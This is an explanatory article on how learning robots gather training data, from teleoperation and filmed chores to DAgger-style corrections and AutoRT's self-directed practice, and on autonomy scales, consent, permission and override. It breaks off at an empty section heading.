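# How learning robots collect data, ask for consent, wait for permission and override people

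## Shared control, supervisory control and the choices they leave open

A learning robot is one whose behaviour changes with data. People may gather the data before the robot starts work, or the robot may gather it on the job. From the data, the robot learns a policy, a rule that turns what it senses, such as camera images and joint positions, into motor commands. A person is usually still involved, and roboticists tend to describe the arrangement by its level of autonomy, which ranges from a machine someone drives to a machine that runs alone. A buyer can use this level to estimate roughly how much of the work is left for her, but she can learn little from it about how the robot will treat her data, her guests or her instructions.

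A household robot learning to tidy a kitchen might have an arm on a wheeled base, several cameras, and a policy that loads plates well and wine glasses badly. To improve, it needs more examples with glasses. An employee of the manufacturer could provide a few hundred by controlling the arm remotely (teleoperation), or the robot could practise alone at night and keep the attempts that worked. Either way, the cameras capture everyone in the room, including the owner's children, her lodger and the plumber, though only the owner accepted the terms of sale.

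If the robot finds half a lasagne on the counter, it could ask whether to throw it away and wait for an answer, or announce that it will do so in thirty seconds unless someone objects. If the owner later reaches to switch on a hob with a tea towel on it, the robot could do nothing, warn her, or cut the power against her wishes.

Four choices remain open: who gathers the robot's data, whose information it may collect, whether it waits for permission before acting, and whether it may ever override a person's refusal.

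### Sharing a task and supervising one

In shared control, a person and a robot work on the same task at the same time. The owner might steer the arm towards a glass with a joystick while the robot adjusts the angle of the gripper. In supervisory control, the robot carries out the task while a person sets goals, monitors the robot and can step in. The owner might ask the robot to clear the table and check on it now and then.

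Supervisory control is older than shared control. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, recounts that William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed it for settings where driving the machine directly was unworkable, for instance because of long signal delays. Shared control followed in the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built software that inferred the task from an operator's inputs and adjusted the motion to suit it. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later. Some researchers reserve it for systems that adjust their own degree of independence, but Hagenow and colleagues treat it as a synonym for "shared control" because the two overlap so much in practice.

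Any shared-control system needs a rule for combining the two inputs, which engineers call arbitration. A simple one is a weighted average. Let *u*ₕ be the velocity that the person commands and *u*ᵣ the velocity that the policy would choose. The arm then moves at

*u* = (1 − α)*u*ₕ + α*u*ᵣ,

with α somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the owner pushes the gripper straight ahead at 10 centimetres a second, while the policy, having inferred that she wants a glass off to the side, would go left at the same speed. With α at 0.3 the gripper moves ahead at 7 centimetres a second and left at 3. At α = 0 she is simply teleoperating. At α = 1 her joystick does nothing, which is worth remembering when it comes to override.

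A person and a robot can also take turns being in control, as when a person carries a robot vacuum from room to room and lets it clean each one alone. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) uses this example for "exchanged control", which it classes with simultaneous control as a form of shared autonomy. The older literature called working together "shared" control and taking turns "traded" control, and classed both as supervisory control. Readers therefore have to check how each paper uses these terms.

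The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which operators carry very high responsibility and have very little to do. The kitchen robot's owner is in a similar position at home. She can stop the robot at any moment, but this only helps if she happens to be looking when something goes wrong with the lasagne.

### Two scales with ten levels each

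The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale sets out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The table follows the shortened wording in *Autonomy*, an online reference chapter on human-robot interaction.

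| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | |
| 2 | Lists every possible action | |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one action | |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Approval-first |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto window |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | |
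| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | |

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent, but they differ widely in practice because they treat silence differently. If the owner is in the shower and doesn't answer the robot's question, an approval-first robot leaves the lasagne on the counter, while a robot that offers a veto window puts it in the bin. In both cases the owner's silence determines the outcome, even though the owner doesn't know there was a decision to make.

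The steps on this single scale also differ in kind. From level 2 to level 6, the computer takes on more of the decision. From level 7 to level 9, it already has the whole decision, and only what it tells the person changes. At level 10 it ignores people, which is different from merely failing to report to them. Still, the ordering is sensible enough for Sheridan and Verplank's purpose, since they were writing about operators and underwater manipulators.

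*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) presents a scale specifically for robots. It divides a task into sensing the surroundings, planning what to do and acting on the plan, and classifies each part by whether the human, the robot or both perform it. In the kitchen, sensing is finding the glass, planning is deciding that it goes on the top rack, and acting is the reach, grip and release. The ten levels, in order, are manual work, teleoperation, assisted teleoperation, batch processing (the person plans and the robot executes), decision support, two levels of shared control, executive control, supervisory control and full autonomy.

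Shared control covers the sixth and seventh levels, and supervisory control is the ninth. At the sixth level, the robot senses, plans and acts while the person watches its progress and may give it new goals if it has difficulty. At the seventh, the robot prompts the person for help. At the ninth, the robot also senses, plans and acts, but a person monitors it continuously and can override it.

This fits poorly with the joystick example. An arm that blends a person's steering with its own is the clearest case of shared control as Hagenow and colleagues define it. On this scale, though, it belongs at the third level, assisted teleoperation, where the person drives and the robot steers away from obstacles. The sixth level, in which the robot does the work and the person may step in, looks much more like supervision. The names of the levels are less dependable, but splitting the task into three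 parts still improves on the older scale because it shows where the person is involved.

### Why one number is not enough

Two hypothetical kitchen robots both clear the table by themselves while the owner watches with a stop button in her hand, so both belong at the ninth level of Beer and colleagues' scale. The first learned from paid operators who drove its arm. It records only people who have agreed to be recorded, asks before it discards food, and never blocks anything its owner does. The second practises unattended at night, stores video of every visitor, discards food unless someone objects within thirty seconds, and cuts the power to the hob when it detects a tea towel. The two differ on all four of the questions above. Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers one of these differences, how they discard food, with the first robot at level 5 and the second at level 6. It has no place for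 the night-time practice or the video. Cutting the power to the hob is harder to place, because a robot can ask permission for nearly everything it does and still block one dangerous act. The ability to override a person is therefore not simply a step beyond level 9.

A second problem is that a robot does many things in one job. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman made this point about such scales in general, as the chapter *Autonomy* reports. They argued that a scale works best when applied to each subtask, and that a single level for a whole task is an average. Suppose a robot wipes the counter and reports afterwards (level 7), moves glasses after a veto window (6) and discards food only with approval (5). Its average level is 6, the same as that of a robot that uses a veto window for everything, including the food. The average hides this difference, which would matter to an owner who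 cares mostly about what gets thrown away.

Kim and colleagues studied what roboticists mean by "autonomy". They collected 500 research papers, published up to July 2023 in four venues for human-robot interaction, that had "autonomy" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 defined it, 98 explicitly and the rest by implication. Kim and colleagues drew on these definitions, and on the philosophy and psychology of human autonomy, to identify six forms of autonomy.

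| Form of autonomy | What varies | Papers (of 235) |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far the human operator stays out while the robot runs | 178 |
| Shared | How far operator and robot are both purposefully involved | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides or learns | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How far its behaviour is left unspecified before it runs | 18 |
| Physical | How far it takes physical action, as in moving freely or recharging itself | 4 |
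| Intentional | How far the robot itself pursues a goal that it represents | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 235 because a paper could use several forms. Four researchers agreed on a method using a sample of 40, but a single researcher classified most of the papers, so the small counts are rough. The largest count, the three in four definitions that come down to the absence of an operator, is hard to dispute.

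Kim and colleagues' taxonomy treats human involvement and robot involvement as independent axes. On the older view, the two sum to a fixed total, so a person who does 90% of the work leaves the robot 10%. A single scale would put a teleoperated robot and a drone swarm in the same place because both keep their operators busy, even though the teleoperated robot contributes no goals of its own and the swarm contributes a great deal. Separating the axes may also explain some contradictory findings. One study in their review found that more autonomy led people to trust a robot more, and another found that it led them to trust it less. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first study varied how often a human intervened, while the second varied how clever the robot appeared.

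The fourth row of the table, non-deterministic autonomy, matters most for a learning robot and is the least settled. It concerns human involvement *before* the robot runs. A robot with a scripted route scores low, and one that receives a destination and finds its own way scores high. Kim and colleagues concede that they do not know how to measure it, and mention counting the "if" statements in the code as one option. That would work poorly for a policy learned by a neural network, because hardly any of its behaviour is written as "if" statements. They also reason that only the human acts before runtime, since the robot is not yet operating. But a robot that practises with wine glasses all night is operating to produce its own training data, which blurs the line between before and during runtime. The category also does not distinguish policies by who supplied the examples, since one built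 from an employee's demonstrations and one built from the robot's own attempts can be equally unscripted.

Other fields have begun to describe robots along several dimensions at once. For hospital robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends four linked dimensions: the robot's own abilities, the advice its software gives, how much of the job gets done before a person has to contribute, and the authority that people keep, meaning who chooses the goals, approves risky actions, can overrule the machine and is responsible for the result. The fourth dimension explicitly covers approval and override, which the ten-level scales do only in part. None of the four covers training data or the consent of the people who appear in it. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro, 2019) proposes seven dimensions for social robots, ranging from appearance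 to how long an interaction lasts, but gives neither topic its own dimension.

### What current systems look like

Most working shared-control systems are more modest than the kitchen robot. Hagenow and colleagues searched three leading general robotics venues for papers from 2020 to 2024 and kept 195. Joysticks, keyboards and similar direct controls were the most common input (54 papers), followed by devices that pass forces back to the hand (44). Only 4 papers used language. The most common applications were assistive robots (49) and general handling of objects (46).

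Forty-one papers used optimisation, and 32 blended inputs roughly as in the formula above. Reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and reward, appeared in 20, and its use grew sharply in the last year of the sample. Imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrations, appeared in 11. A paper could count under more than one method, but it appears that learning was a minority approach to shared control up to 2024 and that research on how to share control developed largely around machines that did not learn from the people they shared it with.

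The evidence on how people fare with these systems is thin. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually means they included no formal user study. Among the studies with more than two, the median was 10, and the small ones often relied on experts such as surgeons. The sample leaves out the main conference on human-robot interaction, which probably publishes larger studies, so the evidence may be somewhat better than these numbers suggest. Even so, laboratory studies with about ten participants are weak evidence for claims about households.

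*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a kitchen system with three levels of control. Its users direct robots with an eye tracker and EEG, which measures the brain's electrical signals through sensors on the head. At the first level, they steer the robot by eye and issue each action by EEG. At the second, they pick a landmark and the robot drives there by itself. At the third, they only indicate what they would like to eat or drink, and the robot does the rest. The user's effort falls sharply from the first level to the third. But the system takes in brain signals at all three, so even people who leave nearly all the work to the robot still give up some of the most personal data a robot could collect.

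### Permission, consent and two kinds of override

That example depends on the distinction between permission and consent, which the literature often blurs. Permission is a person's approval of an action that the robot proposes. Consent is a person's informed, free and revocable agreement to the use of their personal data. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* compares, under the heading of "user consent", a robot that acts only after its user explicitly agrees with one that announces what it is doing and carries on unless the user objects. The first arrangement, which is approval-first, keeps the user aware and in control but requires more communication. The second, which is close to a veto window, requires less communication but may seem to take over the user's autonomy. This trade-off concerns permission, and neither arrangement determines whether the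 robot may keep the video.

The difference between permission and consent matters because different people can give them. The owner can permit the robot to throw away the lasagne, but she cannot consent to a recording of the plumber on his behalf, since he is a bystander, someone the robot senses who neither owns nor operates it. Even if he is happy to appear in the training data, he has no say over the lasagne. Permission also ends once the action is done, whereas consent has to last for as long as the robot or its maker uses the data. If the plumber changes his mind next month, there is also the problem that the policy has already learned from him.

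"Override" also needs two definitions, because it covers opposite events. In a human override, a person stops the robot or replaces its decision, as when the owner presses the stop button or takes the glass out of the gripper. In a robot override, the robot acts against or blocks a person's decision, as when it cuts the power to the hob. Refusal is milder than a robot override because the robot declines an instruction but leaves the person free to do the task herself.

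Some researchers treat a robot's ability to override people as central to autonomy. *Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods* includes among the most complete definitions one that calls an agent autonomous if it can choose to act against the choices of other agents. By that definition, the robot with the hob switch is autonomous even if it asks permission for everything else, while a vacuum cleaner that runs alone all week but obeys every button is not. Hardly any researchers in human-robot interaction have worked with the idea. Kim and colleagues list the ability to disregard human commands as a particularly important kind of decision-making, but found that only one of their 500 papers used it. The computer scientist Reuth Mirsky has, however, proposed a separate scale for levels of disobedience.

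Shared control makes the boundary between helping and overriding harder to draw than these definitions suggest. When the arm blends the owner's steering with its own at α = 0.3, it departs from her command at every instant. But if it has guessed correctly which glass she wants, it carries out her decision more accurately than her hand did. If it has guessed wrongly, the same formula moves the arm away from the glass she chose. An outside observer may not be able to tell the two cases apart. Whether the robot is helping or overriding her depends on what she had decided, which the robot can only infer.

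## Training data collected by people

The policy that guesses which glass the owner wants has to be trained on examples. In manual data collection, people produce these examples by controlling a robot as it does the task or by recording themselves doing it by hand. Once the robot can do some of the task alone, a person can add examples by taking over when it goes wrong.

### Driving the robot

*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process for a two-armed robot on wheels that folds clothes and loads a washing machine. Engineers first divide a long chore into sub-tasks and write a standard procedure for each, specifying where the garment lies, where the robot starts and how the work should go. An operator then controls the robot remotely with virtual-reality equipment. Thirty times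 a second, the system saves images from one head camera and two wrist cameras, 89 numbers describing the robot's state (such as joint positions, speeds and torques), and the 25 commands sent to its joints and wheels.

After the upload, software checks each recording, a vision-language model adds a written description of the task, and a person reviews the result. The set contains 32,518 robot recordings totaling 531.7 hours, an average of about a minute each.

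In *LocoManiLab* (2026), operators decide when a task on the real robot is finished, whereas in simulation the software ends the episode once preset conditions are met. *Ropedia W0* (2026) uses two operators to control a humanoid's walking and hands at the same time, which doubles the labour in each recorded hour. A policy that already has general training may need few recordings. *Uni-VLaT* (2026), which adapts an existing policy to a humanoid with touch sensors, kept only 52 to 63 episodes per task.

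The simplest way to train on such recordings is behavioural cloning. For each saved moment, the policy receives the images, the robot's state and the written instruction, and training adjusts it until its commands are close to the operator's on average. Xu and colleagues trained a policy called XR-2 to turn random numbers into the next 50 commands, which cover a little over a second and a half of movement. The recordings don't include the operator's reasons. If an operator slows down near the stem of a wine glass because it is fragile, the policy is given only the slow movement and has to learn from other examples when to use it.

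Most teleoperation takes place in laboratories or in purpose-built centres with mock kitchens and shops. According to Global Times' *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026), China had more than 70 such centres running by the end of June, with 46 more planned or under construction. One in Beijing has over 150 robots and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside partners. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), released jointly with the robot maker Unitree and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, was instead recorded in real homes in Southeast Asia. Operators drove a Unitree G1 humanoid through chores including setting the table, restocking a fridge and sweeping the floor. The first release has over 500 hours of recordings and more than 148,000 labels for individual steps, roughly one every twelve seconds.

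### Filming chores without a robot

A cheaper method uses no robot. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang's CNN report of April 2026, describes Micro1, a Californian company with about 4,000 contributors in 71 countries. They strap cameras to their heads, do chores from a list, such as cooking, gardening and pet care, and submit at least ten hours of video a week. Together they send in more than 160,000 hours a month, about 40 hours each. Micro1 receives as many hours in six days as the Beijing centre has delivered in total.

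An hour of video of people is less useful for training than an hour recorded on a robot, because the video contains no motor commands. A video of a hand closing on a glass doesn't record how hard the fingers press or which joint movements would produce the same grip in a machine with two metal jaws. How much of this a developer can recover depends on what else was recorded. BitRobot's *RoboCap IKEA 500* consists of video of people assembling furniture and has no task labels, hand poses or camera calibration. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) presents a much richer 500-hour dataset, in which body trackers capture the wearer's movements alongside the video. The researchers also put the same model of camera on the person and the robot, at matching heights.

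Handheld grippers are a compromise between teleoperating a robot and recording human hands. The collector does the chore with a pair of robot-like jaws, each with a camera, so the data show a gripper instead of a hand. Xu and colleagues obtained about 1,000 hours of garment folding this way, from more than 100 collectors in over 200 households with 5,000 different garments. Their teleoperated recordings cover four household settings. Head-mounted cameras also make it easier to record in many homes. *EPIC-Kitchens*, a set of unscripted cooking videos, covers 45 home kitchens in four cities, and *OSCAR* (2026) attributes this range to not having to install or move a robot.

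Two companies claim that such data can replace most or all teleoperated data. X Square Robot reports that about ten human-collected episodes plus one robot episode match an all-robot dataset on the tasks it measured, according to Help Net Security's *X Square Robot open sources its robot-free data collection framework* (2026). Simple AI (2026) trains for the final task on handheld-gripper data alone. On four tabletop tasks, its success rates were within about three percentage points of those from teleoperation. However, it used 3,200 handheld recordings per set of tasks against roughly 300 teleoperated ones, and the robot had the same gripper and wrist cameras as the handheld device. The results therefore don't show that one handheld recording is as good as one from a robot, though handheld data may still be better value at ten to one.

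Yang reports that wages for filming range from $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. Ravi Rajalingam, whose company Objectways also collects such video, finds only about half the footage usable, which puts the wage cost of a usable hour at $10 to $40. Some of his customers pay extra for footage from American homes because kitchens and even broomsticks differ between countries.

Estimates of how much data robots need vary too widely to be of much use. The vice president of robotics data at Micro1, which sells such data, told Yang that it would take "probably billions of hours". At its current rate, Micro1 would need about 520 years to collect one billion. The brokerage GF Securities, cited by Global Times, estimates that robots need at least 10 million hours of multimodal interaction data and that less than 5% of that exists worldwide. Micro1 alone would collect that 5% in a little over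 three months, so GF Securities presumably doesn't count plain video.

### Why copying alone drifts

A policy that only copies operators may not recover from its own mistakes, and more of the same data doesn't fully fix this. Suppose the kitchen robot's gripper arrives two centimetres to the left of where an operator would have put it. The operators didn't make that mistake, so no recording shows how to recover from it. The policy's next command is more likely to be wrong than the last one, and the arm drifts further from anything in the data.

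*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much worse than the expert a policy trained to imitate that expert can perform. Suppose the task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert visits. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε.

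The square arises because one error can lead to many more. Over *T* steps, the policy makes about *T*ε errors on the expert's path. In the worst case, the first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every remaining step wrong, making up to *T* errors. Multiplying *T*ε by *T* gives *T*²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 10, the bound is 10² × 0.01 = 1, so errors add at most 1 to a total cost that can't exceed 10. If errors didn't compound, the bound would be 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. With *T* = 100, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is uninformative because 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each can't have a total cost above 100. The same is true whenever *T* is at least 1/ε.

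Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that a copying policy does this badly on some tasks. It is still a worst case and doesn't reliably predict performance on any particular chore. XR-2 computes its plan ten times a second, so a one-minute fold involves about 600 decisions, and the bound would be uninformative for any error rate above one in 600. Motor commands vary continuously, so applying the bound to them would also require deciding how large a difference counts as an error. Yet XR-2 folded clothes successfully 84% of the time after training only on demonstrations. Small errors probably do less harm when a robot handles cloth than when it handles a wine glass.

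### Labelling the situations the robot reaches

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' remedy. It begins with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. The robot runs that policy, mistakes included, and the expert supplies the action she would have taken in each situation it reaches. Training then starts again on the old and new examples together. The robot runs the resulting policy, which makes different mistakes, and the process repeats. If the gripper keeps arriving two centimetres to the left, the second round of data has plenty of examples of what to do from there.

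Under Ross and colleagues' assumptions, the excess cost is then at most about *uT*ε plus a constant. *u* is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is an error rate in the situations the learned policies visit. The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.01 and *u* = 5, without the constant.

| Steps (*T*) | Highest possible cost | Copying alone (*T*²ε) | DAgger (*uT*ε) |
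|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |

The improvement depends heavily on *u*. A plate in the wrong slot takes a few steps to fix, so *u* is small. If the robot drops a wine glass, no expert can undo it, and *u* may be as large as the whole remaining task. In that case, DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for copying. The guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to *uT*, which means hundreds or thousands of rounds for a long chore. Using the same ε for both columns makes DAgger look better than it should, because the situations a half-trained robot gets into are likely to be harder to learn than the ones an expert passes through.

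Ross and colleagues tried the method on two video games, where it outperformed earlier approaches. In the racing game the expert was a person, but in *Super Mario Bros.* it was a planning program, which can label any situation instantly and doesn't rely on a feel for the controls.

### Taking over when the robot goes wrong

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains how people lose their feel for the controls. If the learned policy drives a car while a person turns a wheel only to show what she would have done, the car doesn't respond to her, so she can't use its response to correct her steering. DAgger can also switch control between them at random, but this feels to the driver like a delay in the steering. In both cases she may start to steer differently than usual, and the policy then learns from her distorted steering.

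In HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), a human expert watches the policy drive a car and takes over when she judges the situation unsafe. She brings the car back to a stable position and presses a button to return control. The system adds her commands to the training data only during these recoveries. It also logs how much an ensemble of neural networks disagrees when she takes over, as a measure of the policy's uncertainty. Some robots use related measures to decide when to call for help.

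Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger, DAgger and further copying of the expert on a two-lane road, where the car had to weave between stationary cars. Each method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 expert labels, and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the half-trained policy held control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect this happened because the steering felt delayed to the human driver. The evaluation used only eight obstacle layouts.

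HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applies interventions to a robot that learns by trial and reward. Here too, the operator can take control at any moment. The system stores the operator's corrections and the robot's own attempts, and the training algorithm repeatedly learns from both. The robot can therefore keep improving through trial and error, which *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that pure imitation cannot do. Such systems can start with a modest number of human demonstrations. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a later example, starts each of its five real-world tasks from 20 successful ones.

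Xu and colleagues' system, published in September 2026, learns by imitation. Several robots run the same policy on complete chores. When one fails or needs correcting, an operator takes control, fixes or finishes the sub-task, and hands back control without restarting the chore. The software saves each intervention with a description of the sub-task, so nobody has to label it afterwards.

A formula then allocates the next round of corrections according to where the policy fails. With ten sub-tasks, as in the experiment, half of the corrections are spread evenly and the other half are distributed roughly in proportion to failure rates. If one sub-task succeeded 58% of the time and the other nine 95%, the weak one would receive about 22% of the corrections and each of the others just under 9%. Under this rule, the kitchen robot would get more practice with glasses but would still get some with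 plates, so it would be less likely to forget how to load them.

### What an hour of a person's time buys

Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of data on clothes folding. With demonstrations alone, the success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours of data to 84% with 120 hours, then levelled off, at 82% with 160 hours. In a separate experiment, three rounds of corrections raised a policy's success rate from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%.

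An hour of corrections may well improve a policy more than an hour of demonstrations, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many hours the corrections took, so readers can't calculate the gain per hour. The two experiments also started from different policies. The corrections began with one at 58%, which had learned ten sub-tasks, rather than the one that had levelled off at 84%. The results are consistent with corrections helping after demonstrations stop doing so, but a direct test would apply the corrections to the policy that had levelled off.

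Recorded hours don't fully measure human effort either, because a person who corrects a robot spends much of her time watching it. If the robot needs help for one minute in ten, each minute of corrective data takes ten minutes of her attention, unless she can supervise several robots at once. Kelly and colleagues compared methods by the number of labels, which doesn't account for time spent watching. In their last round, HG-DAgger gathered fewer labels than planned because the car's policy hardly needed help any more, so each further label took more of the supervisor's time.

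The corrections are also of mixed quality. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of teleoperation supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and all eight were less efficient when they intervened than when they demonstrated a task from the beginning. Taking over halfway through a robot's movement is awkward, perhaps more so on a humanoid. *ROVE* (2026) cites work in which a mismatch at takeover made the robot's hand jump, and treats corrections on humanoids as a mixture of good and bad.

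Recent systems therefore try to learn more from fewer or poorer interventions. *GAINS* (2026) assumes that operators are inconsistent about when they step in, and steers the robot towards actions that are less likely to make them do so. It reports success rates up to 52.5% higher on two real tasks. *UniIntervene* (2026) hands most of the corrections to a second model, which detects unproductive attempts and steers the robot back to a more promising position. It reports 57% fewer human interventions and success rates 8.6% higher than comparable systems, which suggests that much of the operator's work was routine.

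### What people control and what their data miss

A teleoperator controls every movement that enters the data, though the company usually decides which tasks she performs and how. People who film their chores have more choice. Micro1, for example, encourages its contributors to record anything they would like a robot to do for them. The supervisor of a half-trained robot decides when it has gone wrong. This may be the most influential of these decisions, because a mistake she tolerates produces no correction. All these people are typically employees or contractors, like the remote operators of 1X's home humanoid, NEO, and need not own the robot.

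Teleoperation requires spending on equipment as well as wages, because each hour occupies a robot, a control rig and a skilled operator. Some humanoids need more than one operator. Filming requires only a person and a camera, but the person filmed has no say in how her movements will eventually be converted into a robot's.

Both routes leave gaps in the data. Demonstrations mostly show success, partly because operators are good at the task and partly because reviewers discard bad takes. *Ropedia W0* includes failed grasps and recoveries by design, but it is a test set of about one hour of video. Cameras also capture little of what people feel with their fingers. Rutav Shah, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Yang that robots still lack the human intuition for force, friction and uncertainty. The kitchen robot mostly needs that intuition to handle wine glasses.

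Interventions fill in some of the missing failures, but only those slow enough for a person to step in. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly. A glass that slips from a kitchen counter reaches the floor in under half a second, too fast for a supervisor to notice, decide and take over. When the supervisor steps in early enough, her correction replaces the robot's next action, so no one can tell from the data whether the robot would have recovered without her.

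Human data are also limited to what people think of doing. If the kitchen robot's wrist can turn further than a human one, no film of a person shows a movement that uses the extra range, and an operator who steers the arm with their own wrist may never discover such a movement.

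## Training data collected by the robot itself

In autonomous data collection, the robot chooses and carries out the attempts it learns from, so the data aren't limited to movements that people think of. The robot's software repeats six steps: choose a task, screen it for safety, attempt it, judge whether it worked, reset the scene and retrain the policy. Any step can fail, and people still do some of the work in each one.

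Early systems avoided most of the difficulty by sticking to one task. In QT-Opt, which Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues at Google published in 2018, robot arms learned to grasp objects in a laboratory by trial and reward. The figures usually given are seven arms, more than 580,000 attempts and about 800 robot-hours. If the attempts and the hours cover the same period, each attempt took about five seconds, and a person operating one arm at that pace would have needed twenty 40-hour weeks to make as many. Unlike most household chores, grasping suits a robot that practises alone, because a gripper either holds something or doesn't, and letting go of the object more or less resets the scene.

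### Choosing tasks and screening them

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system in which robots found their own tasks in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts across four buildings, with just over 20 running at the busiest times. Most of the robots had wheels and one arm.

A robot drives to a spot with objects in view. A vision-language model, which turns images into text, describes the scene and lists five objects. A large language model uses the description to propose tasks, such as putting a pear into a cup. Given a second prompt, the language model either assigns each task to one of the available methods for doing it or rejects the task with a reason. The software picks at random from the remaining tasks.

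The language model mainly helps to avoid nonsensical tasks. When Ahn and colleagues paired random verbs with objects in view, only 52% of 75 tasks were feasible, because the method produced instructions like "open keyboard". Of the language model's tasks, 83% were feasible. People still had to tell it what they wanted. Adding an instruction, such as to collect gardening tasks, raised the share of relevant tasks from 28% to 61%. The system proposes tasks only for what the camera sees, so staff gathered more than 100 objects, including plastic toys and soda cans, and scattered a different selection around the rooms each day.

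Both prompts include a list of rules that Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. The robot may not injure a person, attempt tasks involving people or animals, handle sharp or electrical objects, or lift anything heavier than a book. The list borrows from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics but ranks the robot's self-protection above obedience. Ahn and colleagues made this change because they thought their robots needed protection from people's requests more than people needed protection from the robots.

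To test the filter, they labelled 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and judged 31 of them unsafe or infeasible. The filter rejected 17 of those 31 (55%) and 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. The 31 include tasks that were impossible for the robot but not dangerous, so the 55% is not a detection rate for dangerous tasks.

All 14 misses were tasks meant for a human operator, whose version of the prompt asked for creative and dexterous movements, and the operators rejected them. In this sample, then, no unsuitable task reached a robot working on its own. That is somewhat reassuring, although the autonomous programs handled only simpler tasks, such as picking up a tea bag.

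A harder test used five scenes with things the robot shouldn't touch, including people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules, only 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe and feasible. With the rules in both prompts, 30 tasks passed the filter and 25 of them were safe and feasible. A person would have to catch the other five. Ahn and colleagues accept that written rules don't remove the need for supervision. Rules can also be too strict. A ban on fragile objects would keep the kitchen robot away from wine glasses, the objects it most needs to practise with.

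### Attempting the task

In AutoRT, a human operator, a learned policy called RT-2, or a short program could control the arm. The program lowers the gripper onto an object, closes it and lifts. The last column of the table is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate.

| Control of the arm | Attempts | Success rate | Successes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking program | 73,293 | 21% | 15,400 |
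| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% | 2,500 |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% | 44 |

The robots gathered most of their data by following a script. RT-2, a learned policy, failed 19 times out of 20 because the offices differed so much from its training data, so the researchers ran it less often. A learned policy can collect successful examples only of tasks it can already sometimes do, so such systems usually start from human demonstrations. Human operators made 4% of the attempts but produced about 14% of the successes, and their movements were more varied.

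The data helped a little when Ahn and colleagues used it to retrain an older policy, RT-1. After retraining, RT-1 picked things up from different heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from 0, and wiped successfully in 3 of 10, up from 1. When retrained on only the operators' recordings, it succeeded in 0 of 24 and 2 of 10. The robots' own attempts may have helped, but two or three lucky attempts would be enough to explain the difference.

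By 2026, learned policies were good enough to attempt tasks during data collection. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to propose tasks to such a policy in deliberately varied wording. An unfamiliar verb or description often changes how the policy moves, so the robot tried a wider range of movements than it would have with standard instructions. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision, though in a laboratory and with objects such as a carrot, a toy polar bear, blocks and a towel.

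### Judging the result and resetting the scene

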